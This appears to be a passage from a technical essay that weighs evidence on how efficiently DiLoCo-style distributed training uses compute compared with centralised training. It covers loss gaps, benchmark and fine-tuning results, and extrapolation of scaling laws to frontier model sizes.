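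The same paper describes a way to get reliable results at several lengths with less compute. The learning rate stays constant for most of the run and then falls to zero over roughly the last 20% of steps, which matched a well-tuned cosine schedule. The final decay can start from any saved checkpoint, so one long run can produce properly finished models at many token counts. The researchers did this every 20,000 steps of a 200,000-step run. Branching one long centralised run and one long DiLoCo run in this way would show how q changes with the token budget. However, the paper tests only centralised training, and DiLoCo might need a different decay period.

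Nesov also criticised the 2023 experiments for lacking good measurements of compute efficiency. After the warm start at step 24,000, a single worker trained for another 64,000 steps. Eight workers use the same amount of compute in 8,000 steps each, which takes them to step 32,000. But perplexity rose after the warm start because the learning rate was warming up again, and by step 32,000 perplexity had barely begun to fall. The curves therefore can't show how well eight workers would have used the single worker's compute.

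Nesov is right about the curves. The q of 0.65 avoids the problem because it comes from comparing finished runs with equal compute. But it was measured at 1,870 tokens per parameter, so it can't be transferred to a run at 20. Nesov adds that INTELLECT-1 doesn't help either, because it had no centralised baseline.

### Overtraining with a fixed token budget

Fixed-token experiments at several budgets avoid most of these problems. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares a 2-billion-parameter model trained with data parallelism and with eight DiLoCo replicas on 26 billion, 260 billion and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 13, 130 and 650 per parameter. The data-parallel models averaged 55.1, 61.8 and 64.5 on text benchmarks, and the DiLoCo models 54.4, 62.1 and 64.9. The team concludes that DiLoCo gains more from extra tokens, but the differences are small. The paper's eight-replica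 runs of a 5-billion-parameter model scored between 69.8 and 70.1 when only the simulated hardware failures changed, so DiLoCo's leads of 0.3 and 0.4 could be noise. The results are better evidence that DiLoCo doesn't fall further behind in long runs than that it overtakes data parallelism.

The most direct test is the overtraining experiment by Charles and colleagues, who trained models on 1, 4 and 16 times the Chinchilla budget, or 20, 80 and 320 tokens per parameter. They used data-parallel training and DiLoCo with one, two and four replicas. They trained on Dolma and, as before, measured loss on held-out text from C4. They reused the best learning rates and batch sizes from the runs at 20 tokens per parameter without retuning.

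On logarithmic axes, loss against FLOP formed essentially parallel lines for every method and budget. Changing the model size or the amount of overtraining affected the loss far more than changing the method did. One-replica DiLoCo was slightly better than the other methods throughout. The parallel lines are good evidence that, for up to four replicas, overtraining doesn't dramatically widen the quality gap. This held without retuning, which is reassuring because the multi-replica runs used much larger batches than data-parallel training.

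The team presents the results only as a graph, which is too coarse for calculating a compute multiplier. In their main runs on C4, the four-replica gap shrank from 0.9% at 335 million parameters to 0.3% at 2.4 billion. That lowers the compute penalty from about 19% to 6%, but such a shift would be hard to see on a graph covering a wide range of losses. The experiment also leaves out eight replicas, which had the largest gap in the main runs, and doesn't test whether overtraining raises or lowers the compute penalty of long merge intervals.

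The compute penalty can change even if the percentage gap in loss stays the same. A constant gap implies a constant penalty if the centralised developer spends extra compute on a larger model with the same number of tokens per parameter. If the model size is fixed and extra compute can only go to more tokens, the penalty rises as the loss curve flattens. For a 2.4-billion-parameter model with the 1.1% gap measured for eight replicas, the Chinchilla formula gives a penalty of 1.26 at 20 tokens per parameter and 1.56 at 320.

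## Loss, benchmark scores and fine-tuned performance as measures of quality

Calculating a multiplier from loss assumes that two models with equal loss are equally capable. Compute thresholds are meant to track capability, which usually means what a model can do after fine-tuning. Because loss is an average, a distributed model could have the same loss as a centralised one and still be better or worse at arithmetic or at following instructions.

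### Equal loss with unequal scores

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that conventionally trained models with the same loss can perform differently on later tasks, and that larger models do better than smaller ones at equal loss. Martens (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argues that the choice of optimiser affects what kind of solution training finds and how quickly it finds it. DiLoCo adds an outer optimiser, so the models it trains may differ in kind from centrally trained ones.

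Charles and colleagues trained a distributed model with eight replicas and 2.4 billion parameters, and its loss was about the same as that of a centralised model with 2.1 billion. If larger models are more capable at equal loss, the distributed model is slightly better than the centralised one, and a q of 0.79 is slightly too low under the "worth" reading.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* comes close to a direct test. It describes 1.5-billion-parameter models trained for many passes over the same billion tokens, and compares runs with the same number of steps. The table shows the results after 5,722 steps. In the HellaSwag benchmark, a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage. Bits per byte is a loss measured on the benchmark's text, so lower is better.

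| Run | Loss | HellaSwag accuracy | HellaSwag bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, batch of 512 sequences | 3.091 | 40.7% | 0.898 |
| Ordinary, batch of 1,024 | 3.122 | 43.2% | 0.904 |
| DiLoCo, batch of 1,024 | 3.128 | 45.8% | 0.903 |

The ranking by accuracy is the exact reverse of the ranking by loss. A multiplier based on loss would put DiLoCo slightly below the ordinary run with the same batch size, while one based on accuracy would put it well above. But the researchers tried four DiLoCo configurations and reported the best result for each measure separately, which favours DiLoCo. Its advantage over the ordinary run with the same batch size also nearly disappears when measured in bits per byte.

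More pre-training compute can make a model worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that a 1-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning than the same model pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the parameters becoming more sensitive to later changes. If quality rises and then falls as compute increases, two amounts of centralised compute can match the same distributed model, so q has no single value.

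### A distributed model that failed after fine-tuning

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (November 2025) reports the most worrying result for DiLoCo. It adapted nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source program that trains a small chatbot from start to finish. It compared a model of about 550 million parameters, pre-trained with eight workers that merged every 100 steps, with a data-parallel model trained for the same number of steps.

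Each model then went through "mid-training", on dialogue plus some multiple-choice and maths questions, and a final stage of supervised fine-tuning. The DiLoCo model kept training with DiLoCo, now merging every 30 steps. In a hybrid version, the team pre-trained with DiLoCo and then switched to synchronous training. The table gives percentage accuracy after the final stage. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the ARC tests cover school science, GSM8K contains maths word problems and HumanEval contains programming tasks.

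| Test | Guessing | Data-parallel | DiLoCo | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 33.0 | 24.7 | 24.5 |
| ARC-Easy | about 25 | 43.6 | 24.0 | 24.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25 | 32.0 | 24.3 | 26.0 |
| GSM8K | about 0 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| HumanEval | about 0 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the DiLoCo model was 13% behind on CORE, a combined score for pre-trained models (0.179 against 0.207). Afterwards it was 87% behind on ChatCORE, which averages the five tests after rescaling them so that guessing scores zero. Synchronous fine-tuning didn't repair the model. The team concluded that training the copies separately had caused an irreversible drift in the model's internal representations.

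### Lasting damage or poor tuning

The nanochat DiLoCo model was already much worse before fine-tuning. Its loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the data-parallel model's, whereas Charles and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.045 with eight replicas at the same model size. On their loss curve, a gap of 0.045 corresponds to a compute penalty of about 1.4, and a gap of 0.15 to 0.20 corresponds to roughly 3 to 4.5. The nanochat model's effective compute was therefore perhaps a quarter of what it used, making it roughly equivalent to a centralised model of 260 to 310 million parameters. This conversion is rough because the training text differed and the nanochat gap is in training loss, not held-out loss.

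The study doesn't show that two models with equal loss can perform differently after fine-tuning. Testing that would have required fine-tuning an ordinary model with the same loss as the DiLoCo model, such as a data-parallel model of about 300 million parameters. If that model had also scored 25% on MMLU, the loss would have fully accounted for the DiLoCo model's poor performance.

Part of the gap probably comes from tuning. The team took its outer learning rate of 0.8 from scaling-law research on DiLoCo by Charles and colleagues, and reports no search of its own. But that research used AdamW inside the replicas, while nanochat uses a mixture of AdamW and Muon. The longer interval is less likely to explain the gap, since Charles and colleagues found that all intervals above one step performed fairly similarly.

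Scores at chance also make the hybrid result hard to interpret. A model that guesses on MMLU scores 25% whether it is close to learning the answers or far from it, so the hybrid could have partially recovered without any change in its score. The tests without this 25% floor are noisy. On HumanEval, the data-parallel, DiLoCo and hybrid models solved 12, 10 and 6 of the 164 problems.

The best evidence of a real effect is that the 13% deficit before fine-tuning became near-total failure afterwards. The fine-tuning loss of the DiLoCo and hybrid models also levelled off well above that of the data-parallel model. Changing optimisers may have contributed, since *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that models forget more when fine-tuned with a different optimiser from the one used in pre-training. It can't be the main cause, though, because the model that used DiLoCo throughout did as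 badly as the hybrid. A fault in the code could also produce this pattern. Poor pre-training seems the most likely explanation for most of the failure, but the study doesn't establish whether DiLoCo did any further damage.

Distributed fine-tuning can also lower a model's quality. *AutoLoCo* fine-tuned Meta's pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B with eight workers. The model scored about 4.4 points lower on IFEval, a test of following instructions, with DiLoCo than with synchronous training. AutoLoCo's adaptive merging recovered only 0.18 points of that drop. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pre-training, so a developer could do it at one site and avoid the drop.

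### Larger models from Google DeepMind

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026) reports much more favourable results. The team trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters on text and images, using a version of Google's Gemma 4 design. They used eight replicas and merged each part of the model every 24 steps.

The table gives average scores on seven text and seven image benchmarks. The q columns are calculated from how fast the data-parallel scores rise with compute, using C = 6ND.

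| Parameters | Tokens | Text, data-parallel | Text, DiLoCo | q from text | Images, data-parallel | Images, DiLoCo | q from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 0.83 | 38.2 | 37.6 | 0.90 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 1.07 | 49.3 | 47.2 | 0.69 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 1.05 | 56.2 | 55.3 | 0.85 |

The team concludes that DiLoCo matches data-parallel training at every size. The text averages support this, but the conclusion overstates DiLoCo's performance on images. The 5-billion-parameter DiLoCo model scored below its data-parallel counterpart on all seven image benchmarks, and the 9-billion-parameter model did so on six. The same pair of 5-billion-parameter models gives an effective-compute multiplier of 1.07 or 0.69, depending on which benchmarks are used.

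These multipliers are imprecise. An extra point in the text average takes about 27% more compute, and an extra point in the image average about 20% more. Across the team's trillion-token runs of the 5-billion-parameter model, the text averages differed by up to 0.4 points and the image averages by up to 0.9. Random variation could therefore account for any of the text results in the table except perhaps the one at 2 billion parameters. The image deficit at 5 billion parameters looks real, but it disappeared in the longer runs, where DiLoCo scored 58.8 and data-parallel training scored 58.7.

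The team then fine-tuned three of the trillion-token models with the same shortened version of Gemma 4's recipe. GMMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with up to ten options per question.

| Pre-training | MMLU-Pro | GMMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| DiLoCo | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| DiLoCo with simulated hardware failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

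The team saw nothing like the collapse in the nanochat study. They reply to that study by pointing out that its DiLoCo model was already worse in pre-training and that fine-tuning doesn't close such gaps. Their results are good evidence that pre-training with DiLoCo doesn't generally ruin a model for fine-tuning.

The benchmark scores are weaker evidence that DiLoCo does no harm. Both DiLoCo models scored about 3 points lower than the data-parallel model on MMLU-Pro. Guessing gets about 10% on that benchmark, so they lost roughly a quarter of the data-parallel model's margin over guessing. DiLoCo did far better than data-parallel training on GSM8K, but its two runs differ by 6.7 points, so part of that gain is probably noise. Neither difference is certain, because there is only one data-parallel run for comparison.

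The experiments also don't cover the conditions that distributed training over slow links would require. The interval of 24 steps is about a quarter of nanochat's. The team reported speed but no benchmark scores for the run they spread across the United States.

### Why accuracy converts badly into compute

Accuracy counts only whether the model's top choice is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.20 and a wrong answer 0.40. More training moves these to 0.30 and 0.35, which lowers the loss on that question from 1.61 to 1.20, but the model still gets it wrong. A little more training moves them to 0.34 and 0.33, which lowers the loss only to 1.08, but the question now counts as right. If the right and wrong answers are nearly tied on many questions, accuracy jumps while the model improves smoothly.

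Benchmark scores stop falling once a model does no better than guessing. The Google DeepMind team showed this unintentionally when they compressed the replicas' updates too far. With two-bit numbers, a 2-billion-parameter model's loss was 32% higher than with 16-bit numbers, and its HellaSwag accuracy fell from 51.8% to 27.2%, close to guessing. But its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ was 61.8%, against 62.0% with 16-bit numbers. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model can get that score by always answering "yes".

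BoolQ makes up a seventh of the text average. Without it, data-parallel training would be 0.2 points ahead of DiLoCo at both 5 and 9 billion parameters, instead of slightly behind. Guessing on all seven text benchmarks would give an average of about 37, so a model could reach that score without any training compute.

Benchmark scores flatten as models approach the highest score a benchmark allows. Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens. The larger model used ten times as much compute, but its accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, was only 82.6, compared with 78.7 for the smaller one. Between these models, one point on PIQA is therefore equivalent to about 80% more compute. PIQA has roughly 1,800 questions, so the choice of questions alone adds an uncertainty of nearly a point.

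Benchmark scores can also fail to reflect extra compute. The Google DeepMind team trained a 2-billion-parameter data-parallel model with 1.125, 1.25 and 1.5 times its normal compute, and loss improved by 0.22%, 0.47% and 0.79%. The text average rose from 60.1 at normal compute to 60.7, 60.9 and 60.8, so a score of 60.8 is consistent with anything from about 1.2 to 1.5 times the compute. With 2.5 times the compute, the loss was lower still, but the table lists a text average of 52.3, which may be a misprint or a failed evaluation.

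*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) adds that prompt wording, leaked test questions and the way a model generates its answers can change benchmark results, and recommends using benchmarks to supplement loss, not replace it. Bits per byte is a useful compromise because it measures performance on a task without depending on which answer the model ranks highest. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* found that bits per byte gave smoother trends than accuracy, and that where the trends were smooth, the best batch size closely matched the one found using loss.

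### INTELLECT-1 without a control run

Large distributed runs usually have no matching centralised run, so analysts compare them with existing models. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. That is close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an Alibaba coding model trained with similar compute at around the same time. Epoch AI gives this as an example of how small the loss from distributed training appears in practice.

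Taken literally, the match implies a q of about 1. But the two developers allocated their compute very differently. INTELLECT-1 trained on 100 tokens per parameter. If Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B also used 6 × 10²² FLOP, it trained on about 4,400. Such heavy overtraining produces a weaker model than the same compute could have produced, so the comparison overstates INTELLECT-1's q. Alibaba's training data was probably better, though, which would have the opposite effect. The index can't separate these influences from the effect of distributed training.

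The choice of comparison model can also reverse the conclusion. Nesov, in his comment on Jacobine's post, judged INTELLECT-1's benchmark results to be similar to those of models with comparable size and token counts. But Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, compared it with Llama 2 7B, which came out more than a year earlier and used about 1.4 times as much compute. INTELLECT-1 scored lower on all seven benchmarks, by 0.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 9 points on MMLU.

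Epoch AI's comparison has the advantage of using models from matching dates. Ho and colleagues estimated that compute requirements halve every eight months. At that rate, a 1.5-fold penalty is equivalent to less than five months of progress, so a comparison model that is half a year older or newer can hide the penalty or double it.

### Covenant-72B and Llama 2 70B

Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over ordinary internet connections. An average of 17 participants contributed to each merge, which happened every 30 steps and used a variant of DiLoCo that transmits only the largest changes. The model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 2 70B, a centralised model of similar size, trained on 2 trillion tokens and used about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

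Each benchmark can give its own multiplier. The q values in the table use a centralised curve drawn through the two Llama 2 models.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Covenant-72B | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 73.8 | 79.6 | 80.9 | 2.9 |
| MMLU | 41.7 | 65.6 | 67.1 | 2.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.1 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 1.6 |
| PIQA | 78.7 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 0.97 |
| WinoGrande | 69.4 | 80.4 | 75.9 | 0.68 |
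| HellaSwag | 76.2 | 84.3 | 80.6 | 0.61 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.0 | 0.16 |

The highest value is 18 times the lowest. Some of the spread is noise, especially for OpenBookQA, which has only 500 test questions. Differences in data probably account for much of the rest. Covenant-72B learned from a newer collection of web text and used a different tokenizer, so a token isn't the same amount of text in the two runs. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "not fully controlled" and suspect that data and training recipes explain the differences better than the distributed method.

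Covenant-72B's training records show how much data can matter. The model finished pre-training on 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including instructions, code and maths. This stage used 1.3% of the tokens, but it raised MMLU from 62.5 to 67.1 and lowered HellaSwag from 81.4 to 80.6. The implied q on MMLU rose from 1.3 to 2.0, and Covenant-72B moved from behind Llama 2 70B to ahead of it on that benchmark.

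Fine-tuning data has a similar effect. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 64.7 on IFEval, compared with 40.7 for Llama 2 70B Chat. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, it scored 39.7, well below Llama 2 70B Chat's 48.7 and slightly below the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

The difference in dates matters most. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, about 32 months before the Covenant-72B paper. If the compute needed kept halving every eight months, a centralised developer in 2026 could match Llama 2 70B with a sixteenth of its compute. Assuming generously that Covenant-72B equals Llama 2 70B overall, its q would be 1.75 against the 2023 model and about 0.11 against a 2026 one. Given the uncertainty in the halving time, the 2026 figure could range from 0.02 to 0.36. Every way in which Covenant-72B's recipe trailed the best of 2026 also lowers that figure, including ways unrelated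 to distribution.

A proper control would be a centralised run with the same data, tokenizer and recipe, which would cost about as much as the original. A cheaper option is to train several smaller centralised models on the same data and extrapolate their loss curve to the size of the distributed run. Lidin and colleagues compared their method with AdamW on the same data at small scale, but not at 72 billion parameters. They report that their method improved scores on the same benchmarks on which Covenant-72B did well.

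## Extrapolating from small models to frontier scale

The largest models for which Charles and colleagues fully tuned both data-parallel training and DiLoCo have 2.4 billion parameters and took about 6.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP each. A trillion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170,000 times as much. Anyone who applies a multiplier from the small runs to the large one relies on four premises:

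1. The quality gap shrinks as models grow.
2. It keeps shrinking past the sizes that researchers have tested.
3. The replica count acts separately from model size, so researchers can measure its effect on small models and carry it over.
4. Frontier developers will train with the same method as the experimenters.

The experiments support the shrinking gap well up to 2.4 billion parameters. The evidence for the rest is much thinner.

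### How q changes with model size

The table shows q relative to data-parallel training, calculated from the losses reported by Charles and colleagues. Each entry uses the worth reading and the slope of the data-parallel curve between that model size and the next smaller one. Charles and colleagues swept the settings for models up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used smaller models to predict the settings at 4 and 10 billion.

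| Parameters | q, 2 replicas | q, 4 replicas | q, 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 180 million | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 335 million | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 550 million | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 2.4 billion | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 4 billion | 1.04 | 0.94 | not run |
| 10 billion | 1.06 | 0.92 | not run |

With eight replicas, q rises at every step up in model size. Noise can't plausibly explain five increases in a row, and other teams have seen the same pattern. In runs by Horoi and colleagues, the loss with eight replicas was 2.4% above that of data-parallel training at 178 million parameters and 1.6% above it at 512 million. Belilovsky and colleagues found that the gap narrowed between the same two sizes for every inner optimiser they compared. The main exception is the study by Thérien and colleagues, in which two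 replicas lost a small lead over data-parallel training as models grew.

### Four replicas at 4 and 10 billion parameters

With four replicas, the gap in loss was 0.020 at 550 million parameters, 0.012 at 1.3 billion and 0.006 at 2.4 billion. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have been close to zero by 4 billion.

Charles and colleagues fitted a separate power law for each method, and the fits lead to the same forecast. Data-parallel loss is 18.129 × N^−0.0953 and four-replica loss is 19.762 × N^−0.0992. The four-replica curve starts higher but falls faster, so the two cross at about 4 billion parameters. By the same calculation, two replicas should overtake data-parallel training at about 2.5 billion parameters and eight replicas at about 10 billion.

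Two replicas roughly matched the laws' predictions, starting slightly ahead at 2.4 billion parameters and staying ahead at 4 and 10 billion. Four replicas, however, did not pull ahead. Their loss was 2.230 against 2.224 at 4 billion parameters and 2.096 against 2.090 at 10 billion, so the gap was still 0.006 at both sizes. (The paper's table lists the gap at 4 billion as 0.18%, but the losses next to it give 0.27%.) Because the loss curve flattens, closing the same 0.006 gap takes about 6% more compute at 2.4 and 4 billion parameters and about 9% more at 10 billion.

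This is modest evidence that the gap stops shrinking. If the loss varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.0032, the largest value reported for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0045. The measured gap of 0.006 at 4 billion parameters is therefore compatible with the predicted gap of zero. At 10 billion, the laws predicted that four replicas would be ahead by about 0.007, and the measured result was off by about three standard deviations, which is harder to explain as noise. Poorly chosen settings for the four-replica run could still account for it, since the team didn't sweep settings at that size.

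The crossing point is imprecise because it depends on the difference between two exponents, 0.0992 and 0.0953, which the paper reports to four decimal places. Rounding alone could put the crossing anywhere from 2.3 to 7.2 billion parameters.

The laws' errors are also larger than the gaps they are meant to predict. When the team tested the laws on held-out losses at 2.4 billion parameters, the average error was about 1.2%, while the four-replica gap at that size was 0.3%. At 10 billion parameters, the data-parallel law predicts a loss of 2.02, but the team measured 2.09, an error of 3.4%.

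Errors that affect both methods equally cancel when an analyst compares them, so the gap between their predicted losses is more reliable than either loss. How much of the error cancels depends on how the scaling laws are fitted. For the separate laws, the held-out errors ranged from 1.0% with two replicas to 1.4% with eight. If these errors were all in the same direction, a difference of 0.4 points would remain, worth about 9% of compute. For the joint law, which fits all replica counts at once, the errors were 1.9% with one replica and 0.8% with eight, and the difference is worth about 28% of compute, as much as the eight-replica penalty.

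### Forecasts for a trillion parameters

The joint law gives eight replicas the same percentage gap at every model size, so q is still 0.61 at a trillion parameters. The separate laws have a steeper slope for eight replicas, so q rises about 37% with each tenfold increase in model size and reaches 1.9 at a trillion parameters. Both forecasts come from the same DiLoCo runs, but an eight-site run of 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of centralised compute under the joint law and 1.9 × 10²⁶ under the separate laws.

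The different baselines used in the two calculations explain only a small part of the disagreement. With one-replica DiLoCo as the baseline, the separate laws still give a q of about 1.5, two and a half times the joint law's 0.61.

Neither forecast is credible at a trillion parameters. The separate data-parallel law predicts a loss of 1.30 at that size, well below the 1.69 to 1.87 that researchers have estimated for the irreducible loss from the Chinchilla data. Those estimates are uncertain, but the curve is already flattening by the 10-billion-parameter run.

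Charles and colleagues also tried three formulas with a constant floor. They published how well each one predicted the held-out losses but not its fitted constants. The shape of each formula still determines how q must behave as models grow. In the table, the three middle rows start from the measured losses of one and eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters. The fourth row also uses the Chinchilla study's value for the floor, 1.69. Every q is relative to one-replica DiLoCo.

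| Formula for the loss | q for 8 replicas as models grow | q at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Joint power law | constant | 0.61 |
| Joint power law plus a floor | constant | 0.73 |
| Floor, with an exponent on N that depends on M | falls slowly | 0.67 |
| Floor, with separate added terms for N and M | falls quickly | 0.14 |
| Separate power law for each replica count | rises | 1.5 |

The third formula had the lowest held-out error of the four joint formulas, at 0.25%. It has one coefficient for all replica counts, so it can give eight replicas a higher loss than one only by making their loss fall more slowly with model size. If N is the raw parameter count, as in the team's other laws, the formula must then predict that the relative gap in loss above the floor widens as models grow. In the measured runs, that gap narrowed between 90 million and 2.4 billion parameters. A formula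 can evidently predict the loss at the next model size well and still get the trend wrong, and the trend matters most for a frontier run.

The fourth formula fitted worse, with an error of 0.43%. But it keeps the gap fixed in absolute terms, much like the four-replica results, where the gap was 0.006 from 2.4 to 10 billion parameters. Closing a fixed gap takes far more compute when the loss is close to its floor.

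### Beyond eight replicas

The sweeps by Charles and colleagues stop at eight replicas. Under their joint law, every doubling of the replica count raises the loss by the same 0.8%. Horoi and colleagues trained up to 128 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model, which merged every 30 steps and shared a fixed token budget. Successive doublings from 1 to 128 replicas raised the loss by 0.5%, 1.0%, 1.3%, 1.9%, 2.4%, 3.8% and 5.0%. A power law fitted to their results for one to eight replicas would predict a loss of about 3.06 at 128 replicas, but they measured 3.355.

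The next table shows their DiLoCo losses as percentages above the data-parallel loss, along with q calculated using the slope between their two data-parallel baselines. They did not report a 128-replica run at the larger size because it ran out of memory.

| Replicas | Gap, 178M parameters | q | Gap, 512M parameters | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4% | 0.57 | 1.6% | 0.69 |
| 16 | 4.3% | 0.37 | 2.8% | 0.53 |
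| 32 | 6.8% | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| 64 | 10.9% | 0.09 | 8.7% | 0.14 |
| 128 | 16.5% | 0.03 | not reported | – |

The q values for 64 and 128 replicas are rough, because the equivalent centralised models are much smaller than any the team trained as a baseline. But the pattern is clear enough to cast doubt on treating the effect of replica count as separate from that of model size. Going from 178 to 512 million parameters removed about a third of the gap with 8 replicas but only about a fifth with 64, so the benefit of model size may be weaker at high replica counts. The team also used a batch four times larger for the bigger model, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of model size.

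*LACCO* (2026), a paper on overlapping communication with computation, includes DiLoCo results for a 134-million-parameter model. Going from 2 to 4, 8 and 16 replicas raised the loss by 0.7%, 2.3% and 3.8%. The last two increases are about twice those that Horoi and colleagues found for the same doublings, probably because *LACCO* kept the other hyperparameters constant instead of retuning them for each replica count.

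Part of the problem is that each replica gets less data per step. With a fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens, each of 128 replicas sees 4,096 tokens, or two sequences of text, before every local update. Merging more often, which a faster network would allow, doesn't help much when a run has too many replicas. Belilovsky and colleagues trained a 178-million-parameter model with 64 AdamW replicas, and its loss was 3.208 when the replicas merged every 30 steps and 3.157 when they merged at every step, compared with 2.880 for data-parallel training. Merging 30 times as often recovered only about a sixth of the gap, although the 30-step and every-step runs also used different outer optimisers.

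Forecasts for frontier training often assume many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), for example, extrapolates from fits at up to 16 replicas to as many as 250 times that number.

### From 8 nodes to 10,000

Epoch AI extrapolates even further, from a 1.5-fold penalty at 8 nodes to 10,000 nodes, which it says would "naively" need six times as much FLOP as centralised training. It doesn't show the calculation, but a power law reproduces the figure. If the penalty is the number of nodes raised to a fixed power, the 8-node figure gives a power of 0.195, and the penalty at 10,000 nodes is 10,000^0.195, or 6.0. Each doubling of nodes then multiplies the penalty by about 1.14.

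The extrapolated penalty at 10,000 nodes depends heavily on the starting figure. It is 2.8 starting from 1.26, the penalty relative to data-parallel training at 2.4 billion parameters, and 8.8 starting from 1.63, the figure from the joint law. The measured penalty also rose by about 19% from four replicas to eight, more than in earlier doublings. If it rose by 19% with every later doubling, the penalty would be 7.9.

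The small-model results suggest that assuming a constant loss per doubling of replicas is too optimistic for plain DiLoCo. At both 178 and 512 million parameters, the penalty in Horoi and colleagues' runs passes sixfold somewhere between 32 and 64 replicas. A frontier model would start from a larger batch, which helps, but 10,000 replicas would use up that advantage. DeepSeek-V3 trained with batches of about 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. Splitting such a batch among 10,000 replicas would give each one 6,300 tokens, close to the 4,096 in the worst of the small runs. Developers could use a larger batch, which DiLoCo tolerates better than data-parallel training does, but the model would then train for fewer steps.

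The replica penalty could be smaller at frontier scale than this extrapolation suggests. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 comes from models of at most 2.4 billion parameters, and the eight-replica penalty was still falling at that size. Epoch AI also describes methods that split a single model across several participants, so 10,000 nodes could hold far fewer than 10,000 replicas. That would avoid much of the replica penalty, but participants would then have to exchange intermediate results within each training step, which causes other losses.

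I would treat the sixfold figure as an illustration of how a modest penalty can grow, not as an estimate. It is probably too low for plain DiLoCo with 10,000 full replicas, but could easily be too high for a run designed to keep the replica count small.

### Better methods and scale-dependent gains

Frontier developers are unlikely to use the 2023 version of DiLoCo with AdamW. Belilovsky and colleagues trained 512-million-parameter models with up to 96 replicas and four inner optimisers. With 96 AdamW replicas, the loss was 12% higher than that of data-parallel AdamW. The gap was 7.7% for Muon, 4.4% for SOAP and 2.1% for SPlus. SOAP and SPlus rotate each gradient matrix into directions estimated from past gradients before adjusting it. SOAP then rescales the values much as AdamW does, while SPlus keeps only their signs.

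If we convert the losses using the slope between the two model sizes in that study, q at 96 replicas is about 0.06 for AdamW and 0.62 for SPlus. Switching the inner optimiser changed q tenfold, more than any plausible effect of model size in the data so far. However, a frontier developer with one data centre could use SOAP, which was the best optimiser for centralised training, and against that baseline the SPlus run has a q of only 0.42.

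Gains from a better method may not carry over to larger models. Horoi and colleagues tested IsoLoCo, which evens out the merged update so that a few directions don't dominate it. With eight replicas, its loss was 2.1% lower than DiLoCo's at 178 million parameters and 2.4% lower at 512 million, but only 1.2% lower at a billion. They suggest that DiLoCo catches up as models grow and that larger models leave less room for improvement.

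Efficiency multipliers for algorithmic improvements can also change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) replaces the usual single multiplier with a function of compute, f(C), so an improved algorithm needs C/f(C) units of compute to match the old one at C units. The transformer's measured advantage over the older LSTM design was 7.9-fold at a loss threshold of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017, it was about 77-fold.

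By contrast, the gain from using the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent was about the same at every scale tested, as was the gain from a bundle of refinements to the transformer since 2017. DiLoCo is mostly a change of optimiser, so the closest precedent in these data suggests that q is roughly constant. I think this is only weak evidence, because adding an outer optimiser and separate replicas is a bigger change than replacing one optimiser with another.

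In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law that recommended less training data than the later Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the error partly to fitting on small models. The old rule was only slightly less efficient at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, so their experiments would not have exposed the mistake. By the compute levels of 2023, the newer rule was about 3.7 times as efficient. A small error in an exponent can likewise stay hidden until someone trains a much larger model. The forecasts of 0.61 and 1.9 differ mainly because of exponents that are less than 0.01 apart.

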